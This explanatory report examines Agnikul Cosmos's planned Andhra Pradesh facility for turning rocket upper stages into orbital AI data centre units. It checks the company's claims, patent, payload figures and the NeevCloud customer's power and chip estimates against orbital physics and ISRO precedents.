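# Agnikul's planned orbital data centre factory in Andhra Pradesh

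## What Agnikul announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Agnikul Cosmos, a rocket company in Chennai, signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh on Friday 13 November 2026. They signed it in Visakhapatnam at the Partnership Summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a business association. Agnikul plans to invest an initial ₹510 crore, about US$54 million, in a facility in Tirupati district that would build orbital data centre units. Each unit is the upper stage of an Agnikul rocket with a customer's AI computing hardware attached. It stays in orbit and runs on solar power. Agnikul's chief executive, Srinath Ravichandran, claims the centre would be the first of its kind in Asia and one of the first anywhere, Shine Jacob reports in *Agnikul to set up Andhra Pradesh facility for orbital data centre units*.

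An orbital data centre runs computing hardware in space and sends the results to Earth or to other satellites. Agnikul would not make the processors. Jacob reports that Ravichandran has proposed that semiconductor companies build the "GPU stack" and bring it to Tirupati, where Agnikul would join it to the rocket. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and the stack is the assembly of these chips with their memory and boards. Ravichandran thinks no chip maker yet leads in GPUs fit for space. Jacob does not name any chip maker that has agreed to supply Agnikul.

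A crore is ten million, so ₹510 crore is ₹5.1 billion. The dollar figure uses the closing rate on the day of the signing, 94.19 rupees to the dollar, as reported in Business Standard's *Rupee strengthens 17 paise to 93.15 against US dollar in early trade* (2026). It is less clear what the money would buy than how much would be spent. The New Indian Express' *Defence manufacturing gains ground in AP with new projects* describes an orbital data centre and rocket manufacturing facility, which is a bigger project than a workshop for fitting computers to upper stages.

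### Why the upper stage is in orbit in the first place

Most of a rocket's weight at lift-off is propellant. As the engines burn it, nearly empty tanks make up a growing share of the remaining weight. According to NASA's *Booster Staging Interactive*, most launchers drop part of themselves on the way up for this reason. In a two-stage rocket, the small second stage carries the payload on its nose and sits on top of the large first stage. When the first stage runs out of propellant, its engine stops, the stages separate, and the second stage lights its own engine.

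The first stage then falls back. It usually burns up or breaks apart and hits the sea, according to a textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. A company that recovers the stage can cut its launch costs considerably, and Agnikul plans to land its own on a barge.

The upper stage has a different fate. It keeps accelerating and tips over towards the horizontal until it reaches the speed at which it no longer falls to the ground. At that moment the engine cuts off, and, as NASA's *Flight To Orbit* explains, both the stage and the payload are in orbit. The speed depends on the height:

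V = √( g₀Rₑ² / (Rₑ + h) )

Here g₀ is the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, Rₑ is the Earth's radius and h is the height of the orbit. Indian Startup News gives the planned height of the first satellite on Agnikul's platform as 350 to 500 km. For those heights, the formula gives orbital speeds of 7.7 and 7.6 km per second. The satellite would circle the Earth every 91 to 95 minutes, or 15 or 16 times a day.

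Reaching orbit takes that sideways speed as well as height. NASA's example is SpaceShipOne, a private spaceplane that reached space but moved too slowly across the Earth to stay there. Agnikul's only flight so far, the Agnibaan SOrTeD test of May 2024, was also suborbital. By early December 2026 no Agnibaan, the company's small rocket, had reached orbit, so Agnikul did not yet have an upper stage there to convert.

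On an ordinary mission, the upper stage releases its satellite and the operator then discards the stage. CRN Asia's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to build India's first AI data centre* contrasts this practice with Agnikul's plan to leave the stage in orbit as a platform. Agnikul calls its patented design a convertible or extendable upper stage. A launch company has to accelerate the stage to orbital speed anyway, and the propellant used to do so is wasted if the stage soon becomes debris. If the stage can support a customer's computers instead, the customer needs to launch less structure of its own.

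But a spent upper stage is far from being a satellite. Engineers divide a satellite into its payload, meaning the camera, radio or computer that does the job, and its satellite bus, meaning everything that keeps the payload working. The bus collects and stores electricity, points the craft, keeps it at a tolerable temperature and handles communications. A normal upper stage needs to do these things only until it has delivered its cargo, while Agnikul's must keep doing them for as long as the customer wants to compute.

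Moin SPM, Agnikul's co-founder and chief operating officer, presents this as the company's selling point. "Rockets are usually a logistics tool," he told Jacob (2026) in *India's next Cloud layer could orbit above Earth*. Agnikul would supply both the launch and the satellite bus, so that customers could concentrate on processors and software and worry less about building satellites. The Tirupati facility would therefore mostly sell satellite buses made from a rocket part.

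A unit that stays in orbit for a long time must also maintain its altitude, which a discarded stage doesn't have to do. The air at these heights is extremely thin but still slows a satellite down. NASA's *Catalog of Earth Satellite Orbits* reports that satellites in low Earth orbit need about four boosts a year when the Sun is quiet. When the Sun is most active, it heats and expands the upper atmosphere, and operators may have to manoeuvre every two or three weeks. Drag is stronger at lower altitudes, and 350 km is fairly low, so a unit there will need a way to raise its orbit or its working life will be short.

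### Low Earth orbit and its varieties

Low Earth orbit covers heights up to about 2,000 km. Satellites generally stay above 180 km because of the atmosphere, according to the European Space Agency's *Types of orbits* (2020). Within that band, the most important choice is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. An equatorial orbit has an inclination of zero and stays above the equator. A low-inclination orbit goes a limited distance north and south of it. NASA counts 35 degrees as relatively low, the inclination of a satellite built to observe tropical rain. A polar orbit passes over or near both poles.

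Launching eastwards into a low-inclination orbit takes less energy because the Earth's rotation already carries the rocket in that direction. At Tirupati's latitude, this provides about 0.45 km per second, or about 6% of the speed the rocket needs. A polar launch doesn't benefit from this extra speed, so the same rocket can carry less payload.

The orbits also differ in coverage. Because the Earth turns underneath it, a polar satellite passes over most of the planet twice in 24 hours, once by day and once by night. A satellite close to the equator passes over the same tropical belt on every orbit. These frequent passes are useful for a computer that has to answer requests from users in southern India.

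A sun-synchronous orbit is a near-polar orbit that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun, so the satellite always crosses the equator at the same local time. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night, and its solar panels are in sunlight for most of the year. Sun-synchronous satellites usually fly at 600 to 800 km, according to ESA. That is somewhat above the range planned for the first satellite on Agnikul's platform, but lower sun-synchronous orbits are possible.

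Agnikul divides launches to these orbits between two states. According to the company's post about the MoU, which ETV Bharat's *Agnikul Cosmos Signs MoU With Andhra Pradesh Govt* (2026) prints in full, the Andhra Pradesh unit is to build the data centre platforms and support equatorial and low-inclination launches. Facilities in neighbouring Tamil Nadu, where Chennai lies, are to support launches to polar and sun-synchronous orbits. This is slightly awkward for a solar-powered product, because the orbits with almost continuous sunlight are among those assigned to Tamil Nadu, while a satellite in a low-inclination orbit at these heights passes through the Earth's shadow each time it circles the Earth. However, Agnikul does not have to launch a unit from the state where it was built, and the post does not specify which orbit the units would use.

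### What the computers would do, and why in space

The two main kinds of AI computing are training and inference. Training creates a model. Thousands of processors work through an enormous amount of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers and constantly exchanging results. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Agnikul's first customer, the Bengaluru cloud company NeevCloud, wants to run inference. Rediff's *Agnikul Cosmos Plans AI Data Centre Prototype Launch* (2026) attributes this choice to inference needing less energy than training. That is true of any single request, but a popular model may use more electricity answering requests over its life than it took to train. The better reason is probably that inference is easy to divide among machines. Each machine can answer a user without exchanging data with the others, which suits a scattered set of small satellites with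 limited power.

The case for moving such work into orbit starts from complaints about data centres on the ground, which use a great deal of electricity and, in many cases, a great deal of water for cooling. Jacob reports that both issues had some effect on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Proponents argue that a data centre in orbit can use sunlight without waiting for a grid connection, needs no cooling water and takes up no land. Google gives similar reasons for Project Suncatcher, its programme for AI computing in low Earth orbit, whose prototype began operating about a month before Agnikul signed. SpaceX, Blue Origin, Axiom Space and the American start-up Starcloud are also working on the idea.

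Moin makes the case more strongly than most. "Cooling comes naturally in space," he told Jacob in February 2026. He added that sunlight provides constant power and that the hardware is physically safer than on the ground. Moin and Agnikul have a commercial interest in their market estimates. He expected the worldwide business to reach $50 billion by 2040, and the company put the opportunity at $3–5 billion within two or three years.

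The claim about physical security is fair, since nobody can break into a data centre orbiting at 7.7 km per second. The claims about cooling and sunlight need qualifying. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer there can lose heat only by radiating it from its surfaces. Only certain orbits get constant sunlight. In others, each lap includes an eclipse, a period in the Earth's shadow when the panels produce no power and the computers must run on batteries or stop. Qazinform's *India announces bold plan to put AI data centers in space*, a brief item relayed from other outlets, lists cooling and power supply among the project's open technical problems, along with radiation, the charged particles that corrupt data in unprotected chips and wear them out.

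The remaining difficulty is the price of launch. An operator in orbit avoids the expense of connecting to the grid and cooling a building, but pays to accelerate every kilogram of processor, panel, battery and radiator to 7.7 km per second, and cannot easily send a technician when something fails. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much computing each kilogram delivers before it stops working.

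### What the memorandum amounts to

An MoU is a signed statement of intent that usually does not bind either side to spend money. Companies sign many of them in Andhra Pradesh. ETV Bharat's *CII Partnership Summit* (2026) counts 109 agreements over the two days in Visakhapatnam, for proposed investments of ₹9,02,484 crore (about ₹9 trillion, or $96 billion). Agnikul accounts for roughly 1/1,770 of that total.

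The state approves land and incentives in a separate step. Between June 2024 and the summit, it collected proposals for 714 projects and approved land and incentives for 526 of them, nearly three-quarters. An approval is permission to go ahead, so the count does not show how many factories have been built. Yo! Vizag's *CII Partnership Summit* (2026) reports that the chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, urged industrialists at the summit to start projects and finish them on time, as well as sign agreements. The government has also said it will track how many agreements produce results and publish the findings every year.

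Agnikul has firmer commitments for other work. Prokerala's *Govt signs pact with Agnikul Cosmos for Rs 200 crore support* (2026) reports that India's central government signed an agreement in September 2026 to give the company ₹200 crore in financial support. The money is for developing a reusable version of its Agnibaan rocket, with both stages eventually reusable. A reusable rocket would help the orbital data centre plan a great deal, but this agreement does not fund the factory in Tirupati.

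Agnikul's dates also need caution. In March 2026 Rediff reported that the company planned to have a prototype data centre in orbit by the end of the year. By November Ravichandran was telling Jacob that Agnikul expected its next launch in the first half of 2027, to demonstrate the reusable rocket and the upper-stage technology. News reports about Agnikul tend to put a finished test flight, a government funding agreement, an MoU and a launch date side by side, though they are very different kinds of evidence. It therefore matters whether each part of the plan, from the rocket to the factory, already exists, has committed funding, or has so far only been announced.

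## 2017 to 2025: the Agnibaan rocket and an upper stage that stays in use

Ravichandran and Moin founded Agnikul in December 2017 with Satyanarayanan Chakravarthy, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in Chennai, and Janardhana Raju. They worked from the institute's National Centre for Combustion Research and Development. IIT Madras' *Agnikul Cosmos* describes Ravichandran as an electrical and aerospace engineer who had worked in risk management on Wall Street, and Moin as an aeronautical engineer with manufacturing experience. According to Agnikul's *Making Space Transportation Configurable and Reliable*, the founders thought small satellites needed a more accessible and flexible way into orbit than existing rockets offered.

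CXOToday's *Agnikul Cosmos secures patent for its single piece 3D printed rocket engines* reports that in December 2020 Agnikul became the first Indian company to sign an agreement with the national space agency, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), to use its expertise and test facilities. What followed included engine tests at an ISRO centre, an ISRO flight termination system (which ends the flight if a rocket strays) and a private launchpad at Sriharikota, ISRO's spaceport in Andhra Pradesh (Chakravarthy, 2022). The rocket has run late. Agnikul first hoped to launch it in 2021, and then by the end of 2022.

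### How Agnibaan works

Agnibaan, Sanskrit for "arrow of fire", is about 18 m tall and 1.3 m across, and is designed to weigh about 14 tonnes at lift-off. It has two stages, and customers can add a small third one, the "baby stage", which sits beside the satellite inside the nose. The first stage has four to seven engines. The second has one, with a wider nozzle that gets more thrust from the exhaust in a vacuum.

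The variable number of engines is Agnikul's main selling point as a launch company, because a customer with a light satellite would pay for a smaller rocket. But Agnikul concedes in *Ready to take your mission to new heights?* that "removing a few engines and flying is more involved than it sounds". Seven engines, each with a design thrust of 25 kN, would give 175 kN, which is enough to lift the rocket's weight of 137 kN. Four would give only 100 kN, so a four-engine Agnibaan has to carry much less propellant as well as a lighter satellite. The autopilot also has to control a vehicle that handles differently.

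The engines burn aviation turbine fuel, the kerosene that airliners use, with liquid oxygen. Indian engineers call this combination semi-cryogenic because only the oxygen has to be extremely cold. Both liquids are sold almost everywhere, which suits Agnikul's plan to take its launchpad apart and move it to other sites. But liquid oxygen boils away, which matters for a stage that has to stay in orbit.

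Agnikul prints each engine in one piece from Inconel, a nickel alloy that stays strong when hot. Agnikul's *Building blocks for Limitless Innovation* contrasts this with ordinary rocket engines, for which workers weld and braze together thousands of parts over several months. The printed piece includes the injector, which sprays the propellants into the chamber, and the channels that cool the walls. Technicians then scan it for hidden flaws, heat-treat it, grind it and clean it. The scan is important because they can't remove and replace a faulty section of a one-piece engine. NITI Aayog's *Agnikul’s 3D-Printed Rocket Redefines India’s Space Ambitions* (2025), a page from the Indian government's policy institute, puts output at up to two engines a week. At that rate, the eight engines for a full-size Agnibaan would take about a month to make.

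The pumps that force propellant into the high-pressure combustion chamber are also unusual. Most large rockets drive them with a turbine that burns some of the propellant, but Agnibaan uses batteries and electric motors. The Department of Science and Technology calls it the first Indian launch vehicle to do so. This makes the engine simpler and lets the flight computer adjust the thrust by changing the motors' speed. However, a flat battery weighs as much as a full one, while a turbine's fuel leaves the rocket as it burns. An Agnibaan upper stage would therefore reach orbit carrying used batteries. Solar panels could in principle recharge them, but batteries built to deliver very high power for a few minutes are poorly suited to years of low-power use.

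It isn't entirely clear which engine the upper stage will have. In earlier descriptions, both stages use Agnilet, the engine Agnikul has flown, but on the current product page they use Agnite, a larger engine that Agnikul still listed as under development in July 2026.

### 100, 300 or 500 kg

Payload figures for Agnibaan differ between sources by a factor of five. All the figures are for an orbit of about 700 km, so altitude does not explain the difference.

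The lowest payload figure is the oldest. Shephard Media's *Indian industry fills gaps for small satellites*, published when Agnikul was first testing its engine, gives 100 kg to an altitude of 700 km, and the company's 2021 patent filing also uses a 100 kg payload as its example. The India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal's entry on a government-backed project to develop the rocket shows the change of plan, as it is titled *Development and Commercialisation of Modular Configurable Launch Vehicle for 100 Kg Payload* but describes a rocket that carries up to 300 kg.

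By the time of the 2024 test flight, the usual maximum payload was 300 kg. The Department of Science and Technology gives a range of 30 to 300 kg, which it attributes to the rocket's configurable design, so the versions with fewer engines presumably carry the lightest payloads. It adds that the launch cost stays the same across the range, which must mean the cost per kilogram.

The figure of about 500 kg comes from Agnikul's current product page, which shows Agnite on both stages. It seems to apply to an orbit inclined at 45 degrees, where the Earth's rotation still contributes about 0.33 km per second. Even if the older 300 kg figure was for a polar orbit, which gets no such help, the change in launch direction would account for well under 100 kg of the increase, assuming the upper stage and payload together weigh about 600 kg when they reach orbit. The rest has to come from a more powerful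 rocket, so 500 kg is best read as a target for the next version of Agnibaan. No flight has yet tested any of the three figures.

The solar panels, radiators and extra electronics that turn Agnibaan's upper stage into an orbital data centre unit use part of the rocket's payload capacity, so the mass of computers a customer can send up is lower than the quoted payload figures.

### The flight of 30 May 2024

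Agnikul's only flight so far used a much smaller vehicle. The Suborbital Technology Demonstrator, or SOrTeD, was a single-stage rocket 6.2 m tall with a mass of about 575 kg. Its one Agnilet engine produced 6.2 kN of thrust, about 10% more than the vehicle's weight. After four abandoned attempts, it lifted off from Agnikul's own pad at Sriharikota at 7.15 am.

SOrTeD flew for two minutes and reached 8,076 m before it fell into the sea, according to India Weekly. A figure of 20 km also circulates, but it is too high for the hardware. Even without air resistance, an engine of that thrust, burning for the planned 70 seconds, would lift 575 kg to only roughly 10 km.

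Agnikul announced that the flight had met all its objectives. Mehta (2024), in *Indian Space Progress #16*, agrees that it succeeded as a controlled test with about a minute of powered flight, but points out that it did not reach space, as many reports implied, and was never meant to. Mehta also complains that the company neither livestreamed the launch nor published basic flight data. In the unofficial video, the engine seems to stop about five seconds early. Since Agnikul did not release the intended trajectory, outsiders can't tell whether this mattered.

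The flight showed that a rocket engine printed in one piece could work in the air, which Agnikul describes as a world first. The company's autopilot and electronics steered the vehicle. Its launch crew and pad also worked, and ISRO's termination system was not used.

But SOrTeD did not test most of what makes an orbital rocket difficult. It had no electric pumps like those planned for Agnibaan. The product page shows compressed nitrogen and helium pushing the propellants out of the tanks. It had only one engine, so it could not test a cluster, and that engine produced a quarter of the thrust Agnibaan needs from each of its engines. It also had only one stage, so it could not test separation, lighting an engine in a vacuum, or the upper stage that must work in space for the data centre plan. Its speed when the engine stopped was probably below 0.3 km per second, while orbit requires about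 7.7 km per second.

In 2024, Agnikul planned to attempt an orbital launch in 2025. Mehta doubted that it would, and it did not. The company now plans to make the attempt on Mission-02, its next flight.

### What the patent covers

Agnikul says the convertible upper stage is patented technology, but the patent describes something rather different from the platform in the company's announcements.

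The document is almost certainly US patent 12,466,582, which Ravichandran and a co-inventor filed in December 2021 and the US patent office granted on 11 November 2025. Justia's *Combined launch vehicle and satellite system* reproduces the text. Linking the patent to the convertible stage requires a small inference from two news reports. DT Next's *Agnikul unveils plans to build fully-resusable rockets* reports that a patent on "combined launch vehicle and satellite systems" is central to Agnikul's work on reuse. The Free Press Journal's *Space startup Agnikul Cosmos raises 150 crore in fresh funding round* mentions a "recently-granted patent" that extends the working life of upper stages.

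In the patent, the satellite and the upper stage are a single structure, with the propellant divided among separate sets of tanks. The flight goes as follows:

1. The engine draws first on the lower set of tanks.
2. When these are empty, valves close the pipes leading to them and the pipes disconnect. A clamp band or a pneumatic device then releases the tanks.
3. The vehicle coasts for a short time while the supply switches to the upper set.
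4. The engine empties the upper set, and the vehicle sheds those tanks in the same way. The pipes go with them, as do the batteries that operated the separation mechanism.
5. What remains enters its final orbit as the satellite.

There is no payload release in this sequence, because "the satellite itself is an upper stage". The purpose is to save weight. A rocket's gain in speed depends on how much lighter it becomes:

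Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ is the mass after it. A hypothetical 2,000 kg stage with 1,600 kg of propellant, 100 kg of tanks and an exhaust speed of 3.5 km per second gains 5.63 km per second if it keeps its tanks. If it drops half of them when half the propellant is gone, it gains 5.95 km per second. The extra 0.32 km per second is useful, and the inventors have missions to high orbits and other planets in mind. They modelled one to five separations and found that the benefit to payload came mainly from the first two.

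The text does not mention solar panels, computers or equipment belonging to anyone else, nor does it cover pointing, temperature control or how long the satellite should last. The last step is also unclear. The payload is supposed to go on to its final orbit after the vehicle has shed all its used tanks, but by then the main engine has no propellant left. Presumably the satellite has small thrusters of its own.

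The patent's first claim, which defines the protected invention, requires two sets of tanks that come off in flight. On a plain reading, the patent would not cover a competitor that kept its tanks and bolted solar panels to them. Agnikul's publicity is about making use of structure that is already in orbit, but a stage that drops its tanks leaves less structure on which to mount panels and radiators.

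Another filing may cover the hosting of equipment. GreyB's *AgniKul Cosmos Patents* (2025) counts 51 patent documents in six families, nine of them granted. TREA's *Srinath Ravichandran* lists a US application on modular launch vehicles, as well as the ones on the engine and the combined system.

Agnikul's patents outside the United States are also harder to confirm. Rediff reported in July 2026 that the company holds patents on the convertible stage in India, the United States and Europe. The Indian application dates from December 2020, and Vakilsearch's *A Combined Launch Vehicle and Satellite System* lists it as published and shows no grant. The last document listed is a January 2024 notice of a hearing that March, so a grant may well have followed.

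### Turning a spent stage into a satellite

In an interview for NDTV's *Uninterrupted Solar Power, Free Cooling*, S. Nani, an avionics engineer at Agnikul, explains that the upper stage becomes a satellite once it has finished its work as a rocket. Solar panels on either side produce electricity, and the computers sit in a black structure on top. One side of the craft faces the Sun, while the other radiates heat into deep space. On an ordinary commercial flight, the stage would release its satellite before it began operating as a data centre.

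When the engine stops and the stage begins its second job, its tanks still hold some kerosene, liquid oxygen and pressurised gas. The oxygen warms up and boils, so the stage has to vent it before the pressure bursts the tank. Venting pushes the stage around, and the stage has to stop any tumbling before its panels can produce steady power.

An upper stage normally runs on batteries for well under a day. In a low-inclination orbit at 350 to 500 km, the platform spends up to 36 minutes of each lap in darkness, so it needs solar panels, a charging system and batteries that can charge and discharge 15 or 16 times a day, or about 17,000 times over three years.

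It must also keep pointing in the right direction. Rockets often turn themselves with jets of stored gas, as SOrTeD did, but the gas runs out. Long-lived satellites mostly use spinning wheels and magnetic coils, which need only electricity. Pointing is critical here because Nani's cooling depends on it. If the craft drifts, the panels turn away from the Sun and the radiator may turn towards it, so power and cooling can fail together.

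A launch vehicle's radio mainly transmits the vehicle's condition to the ground for a few minutes, but a data centre's radio has to receive commands, software and customers' requests, and send back answers, for as long as the data centre operates. The guidance electronics must keep working that long too. Agnikul's autopilot uses low-cost sensors, which are reasonable for a flight of minutes, but radiation has much longer to damage them in orbit.

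Nani aims to keep the upper stage working for one to three months on the first flight. Narendra Sen, NeevCloud's chief executive, expects production versions to last three to five years. The target for the first flight is modest, and another Indian rocket stage has already met it.

### ISRO's earlier platform, and the claim to be first

ISRO has been doing this with the fourth and last stage of its Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV). After the stage releases its satellites, it becomes the PSLV Orbital Experimental Module, or POEM. Solar panels wrapped around the stage's tank charge a lithium-ion battery. The module uses sun sensors, gyroscopes, a magnetometer and satellite navigation to work out where it is and which way it faces, and small helium jets to turn. Controllers on the ground can send it commands.

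The first POEM flew in June 2022 with six payloads. The next three carried seven, nine and 24, for a total of 46 by the end of 2024. The third stayed in orbit for nearly three months and the fourth for a little over three. Indian slides published by the United Nations' space office (UNOOSA, 2023) advertise the stage to scientists and students as a "high cost platform at no extra cost". Agnikul makes the same argument three years later and adds a data centre.

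NDTV makes the same comparison and credits Agnikul with taking the idea further, into active computing. But ISRO's fourth POEM had already carried a small AI computer from the Indian start-up TakeMe2Space.

The United States reused upper stages before ISRO did. From 1959, the Agena stage stayed attached to the Corona spy cameras and supplied their power and pointing. Rocket Lab's Electron is a small rocket with electric pumps, much like Agnibaan. In 2020, after the last stage of one Electron flight had released a customer's satellite, Rocket Lab turned the stage itself into a working satellite. Agnikul's patent cites a 2005 American patent in which the rocket's guidance unit stays with the payload and serves as its satellite bus.

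Jacob, in *Agnikul to host orbital data centre, ropes in NeevCloud as first customer*, quotes Moin's claim that Agnikul is "globally the first to use an upper-stage platform". As stated, this is wrong. Jacob's own claim is narrower: Agnikul is the first company to offer a patented extendable upper stage as a satellite bus for a data centre. That may be true, but largely because the claim is so heavily qualified, and the US patent does not include a data centre. A private company selling the whole package, with a stage that supports power-hungry processors for years, would be new. POEM's experiments were mostly small and ran for weeks or months, so ISRO's success is good evidence that Agnikul can manage its first demonstration but weak evidence that it can deliver the commercial product.

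Agnikul also counts the convertible stage as part of making Agnibaan fully reusable. In its post about the agreement with Andhra Pradesh, which ETV Bharat printed, the company describes the upper stage as "kept alive and extended beyond just one mission". This stretches the meaning of "reusable". Unlike a recovered first stage, an upper stage that hosts computers never launches again, so every orbital data centre unit uses up a new stage, including its engine.

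### Bringing the stage down

Ravichandran presents the design as an answer to space debris, because repeated launches leave dead stages in orbit and Agnikul would make them useful. It is reasonable not to count the stage as waste while it works and responds to commands. If it replaces a separate satellite, it also leaves one object in orbit instead of two.

But the problem it solves is fairly small at Agnikul's planned heights. The third and fourth POEMs both ended up at about 350 km, and drag brought them down within about three months. A stage abandoned at 500 km typically takes some years to come down. Agnikul wants to keep each converted stage in orbit for as long as a customer is paying, so it will stay up longer than a discarded one at the same height. Large solar panels make it more likely to be hit and increase its drag. Without boosts, a unit at 350 km would last roughly Nani's one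 to three months, far short of Sen's three to five years.

In the patent's design, the last set of tanks would also become debris if the stage shed it after reaching orbit. Dropping the tanks slightly earlier would avoid this. At 350 km, tanks released 0.1 km per second short of orbital speed would fall back into the atmosphere within half an orbit. The satellite would then have to make up the missing speed with its own thrusters, which the patent leaves out.

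In India, a private company needs authorisation from IN-SPACe, the government body for private space activity, to launch a rocket or operate a satellite. In 2024, IN-SPACe issued detailed guidelines to implement the 2023 national space policy. Mehta reports the analyst Ashwin Prasad's criticism that the body has to promote the companies it regulates. But it has a strong reason to be careful, because India is liable under United Nations treaties if an Indian company's stage causes damage.

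The technical standards come from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, of which ISRO is a member. Under these standards, operators should empty the tanks and make the batteries safe at the end of a mission, so that nothing explodes later, and should remove the object from low Earth orbit within 25 years. Drag alone would normally bring an object down from 500 km in that time. In April 2024 ISRO added the more ambitious goal of making all Indian missions, public and private, debris-free by 2030, but there is no penalty for missing it.

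On ISRO's third POEM flight, after the stage had released its satellite at 650 km, controllers restarted its engine, lowered the orbit to 350 km and vented the remaining propellant before the experiments began. That stage, the PSLV's fourth, burns liquids that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. Agnibaan's upper stage could do something similar in the first hours after launch, but its main engine is useless once its liquid oxygen has boiled away. An orbital data centre unit would need a second propulsion system with a storable propellant to leave orbit on command after three years, or to dodge another satellite in the meantime.

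## February 2026: the first customer's satellite and a check of its figures

Agnikul announced NeevCloud as the first customer for its convertible upper stage on 12 February 2026. NeevCloud was founded in 2024 and belongs to RackBank, an Indian data centre operator. Under the two companies' MoU, Agnikul supplies the rocket and the platform, while NeevCloud supplies the computers and manages the work they do, according to W.Media's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to launch India’s first indigenous AI data center* (2026).

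In The New Indian Express' *AgniKul Cosmos to host AI data centre for NeevCloud in space*, Ravichandran calls the deal a contract for several missions over three to four years, which sounds firmer than an MoU. He does not disclose its value, and it isn't clear how much NeevCloud has promised to buy.

In a July 2026 Outlook Business interview, *Agnikul Eyeing 50 Satellite Launches Annually, Says Founder Srinath Ravichandran*, Ravichandran explains how Agnikul would charge customers. A customer would pay once to launch its own equipment, priced by the kilogram, and then pay monthly rent for the platform. In his example, a $1 million satellite consists of a $500,000 camera and $500,000 of supporting hardware. Agnikul would supply the supporting hardware at a discount and spread the price over 60 months. NeevCloud's computers would take the place of the camera. The rent depends on the stage working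 for all 60 months.

NeevCloud is small for a company ordering a satellite constellation. Inc42's *The Cloud Beyond The Clouds* (2026) reports that NeevCloud has revenue of less than $1 million and that RackBank, which raised $16.5 million in March 2025, will pay for the pilot. The pilot should cost up to ₹10 crore (about $1 million). At that price, 600 satellites would cost $600 million, about 36 times what RackBank raised. NeevCloud accepts that it will need more money as the network grows.

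### The stated design

Vishwakarma's article for Indian Startup News, *Agnikul Cosmos and NeevCloud plans to launch AI data-centre platform*, gives most of the design figures. CRN Asia gives the same ones and attributes the workload to the companies. Neither article includes a power figure. Sen at NeevCloud gives a power estimate in Inc42 and in Computer Weekly's *India aims for the stars with orbital datacentres* (2026).

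| Quantity | Stated figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Payload capacity | Up to 500 kg | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| Hosting platform | About 100 kg of that capacity | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| First satellite | 300–350 kg | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| | About 250 kg | NDTV |
| AI chips | About 500 | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| Power | 10–15 kW, later 50 kW, 200 kW or more | Inc42, Computer Weekly |
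| Altitude | 350–500 km | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| | Roughly 300 km | Inc42 |
| Workload | 10 million requests a day, or up to 100,000 simultaneous users | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| Fleet | 30–40 satellites by 2027, over 600 by 2030 | Vishwakarma, CRN Asia |
| | Over 600 within three years | W.Media, Computer Weekly |

The mass figures are slightly inconsistent. The platform and the satellite together come to 400–450 kg, and Vishwakarma assigns the remaining 50–100 kg to "data centre modules", although the satellite already includes the chips, storage and computers. NDTV's lighter module may be a reduced version for the first flight.

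The figures of 500 chips and 10–15 kW come from different articles, so the companies may not have meant them to describe the same machine. They are compatible only if the machine uses a particular kind of chip.

### 20 watts for each chip

Dividing 10 kW among 500 chips gives 20 W each, or 30 W at the top of Sen's range. The chips would get less than that, because the memory, storage and radio also need power. A GPU for a ground data centre typically draws 700 W or more, so 10 kW would run about 14 of them, with no power left for anything else. The co-founder of Starcloud, an American start-up, says in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that its first satellite has five GPUs and about 1 kW of power. That is about 200 W per GPU, so 500 of them would need about 100 kW.

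Twenty watts is enough for the kind of processor used in robots, drones and smart cameras, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules. Inc42 reports that GalaxEye, another Bengaluru company, is considering one of these modules for its own orbital computing. Sen told Inc42 that NeevCloud would probably use custom ASICs instead of GPUs. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, does one kind of calculation and uses less energy than a more flexible chip. ASICs would suit the power budget much better than the GPU stacks Agnikul asked chip makers for in November. Sen also wants the chips hardened against radiation.

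The workload is believable for this class of chip if the requests are small. Ten million requests a day is 116 a second, so each of the 500 chips would take a new request every 4.3 seconds and use about 86 joules on it.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each one. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, takes up about 4 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter. A 20 W chip might read 100 GB a second, enough to produce 25 tokens a second, or an 80-word answer in about 4.3 seconds. Handling several requests in one batch would raise the total considerably, so a satellite like this could plausibly give 10 million short answers a day, or sort 10 million images. It could not run the largest models at anywhere near that rate. A model with a trillion parameters would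 take up 500 GB at the same compression and would have to be spread over dozens of these chips, which would then spend much of their time exchanging data.

The figure of 100,000 simultaneous users holds only if most of them are connected but not asking for anything. At 116 requests a second, that many users would average one request each every 14 minutes.

### Panels, shadow and batteries

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 W to each square metre facing the Sun. NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026) gives 30% as the nominal efficiency of current space solar cells, so a square metre yields about 400 W. The panel area for 10 kW is therefore:

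A = 10,000 / (1,361 × 0.30) = 24.5 m²

A 15 kW supply needs 37 m². These are minimum areas for new panels that directly face the Sun. Radiation, contamination and darkening of the cover glass all reduce the output over the years. Agnibaan is only 1.3 m across, so panels folded to that width would have to extend more than 9 m on each side of the stage to provide 10 kW. The most powerful array in NASA's list of products for small spacecraft supplies 2.5 kW. Large communications satellites carry arrays of 10 kW and more, but this is well beyond what a small satellite normally has.

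This area also leaves out eclipses. When the Sun lies in the plane of a circular orbit, the fraction of each lap in shadow is:

f = (1/π) arcsin( Rₑ / (Rₑ + h) )

At a height of 400 km, this gives 39% of each orbit in shadow, or 36 of 92.6 minutes. The tilt of the Earth's axis moves the Sun out of an equatorial orbit's plane for most of the year, but this shortens the time in shadow by only about a minute.

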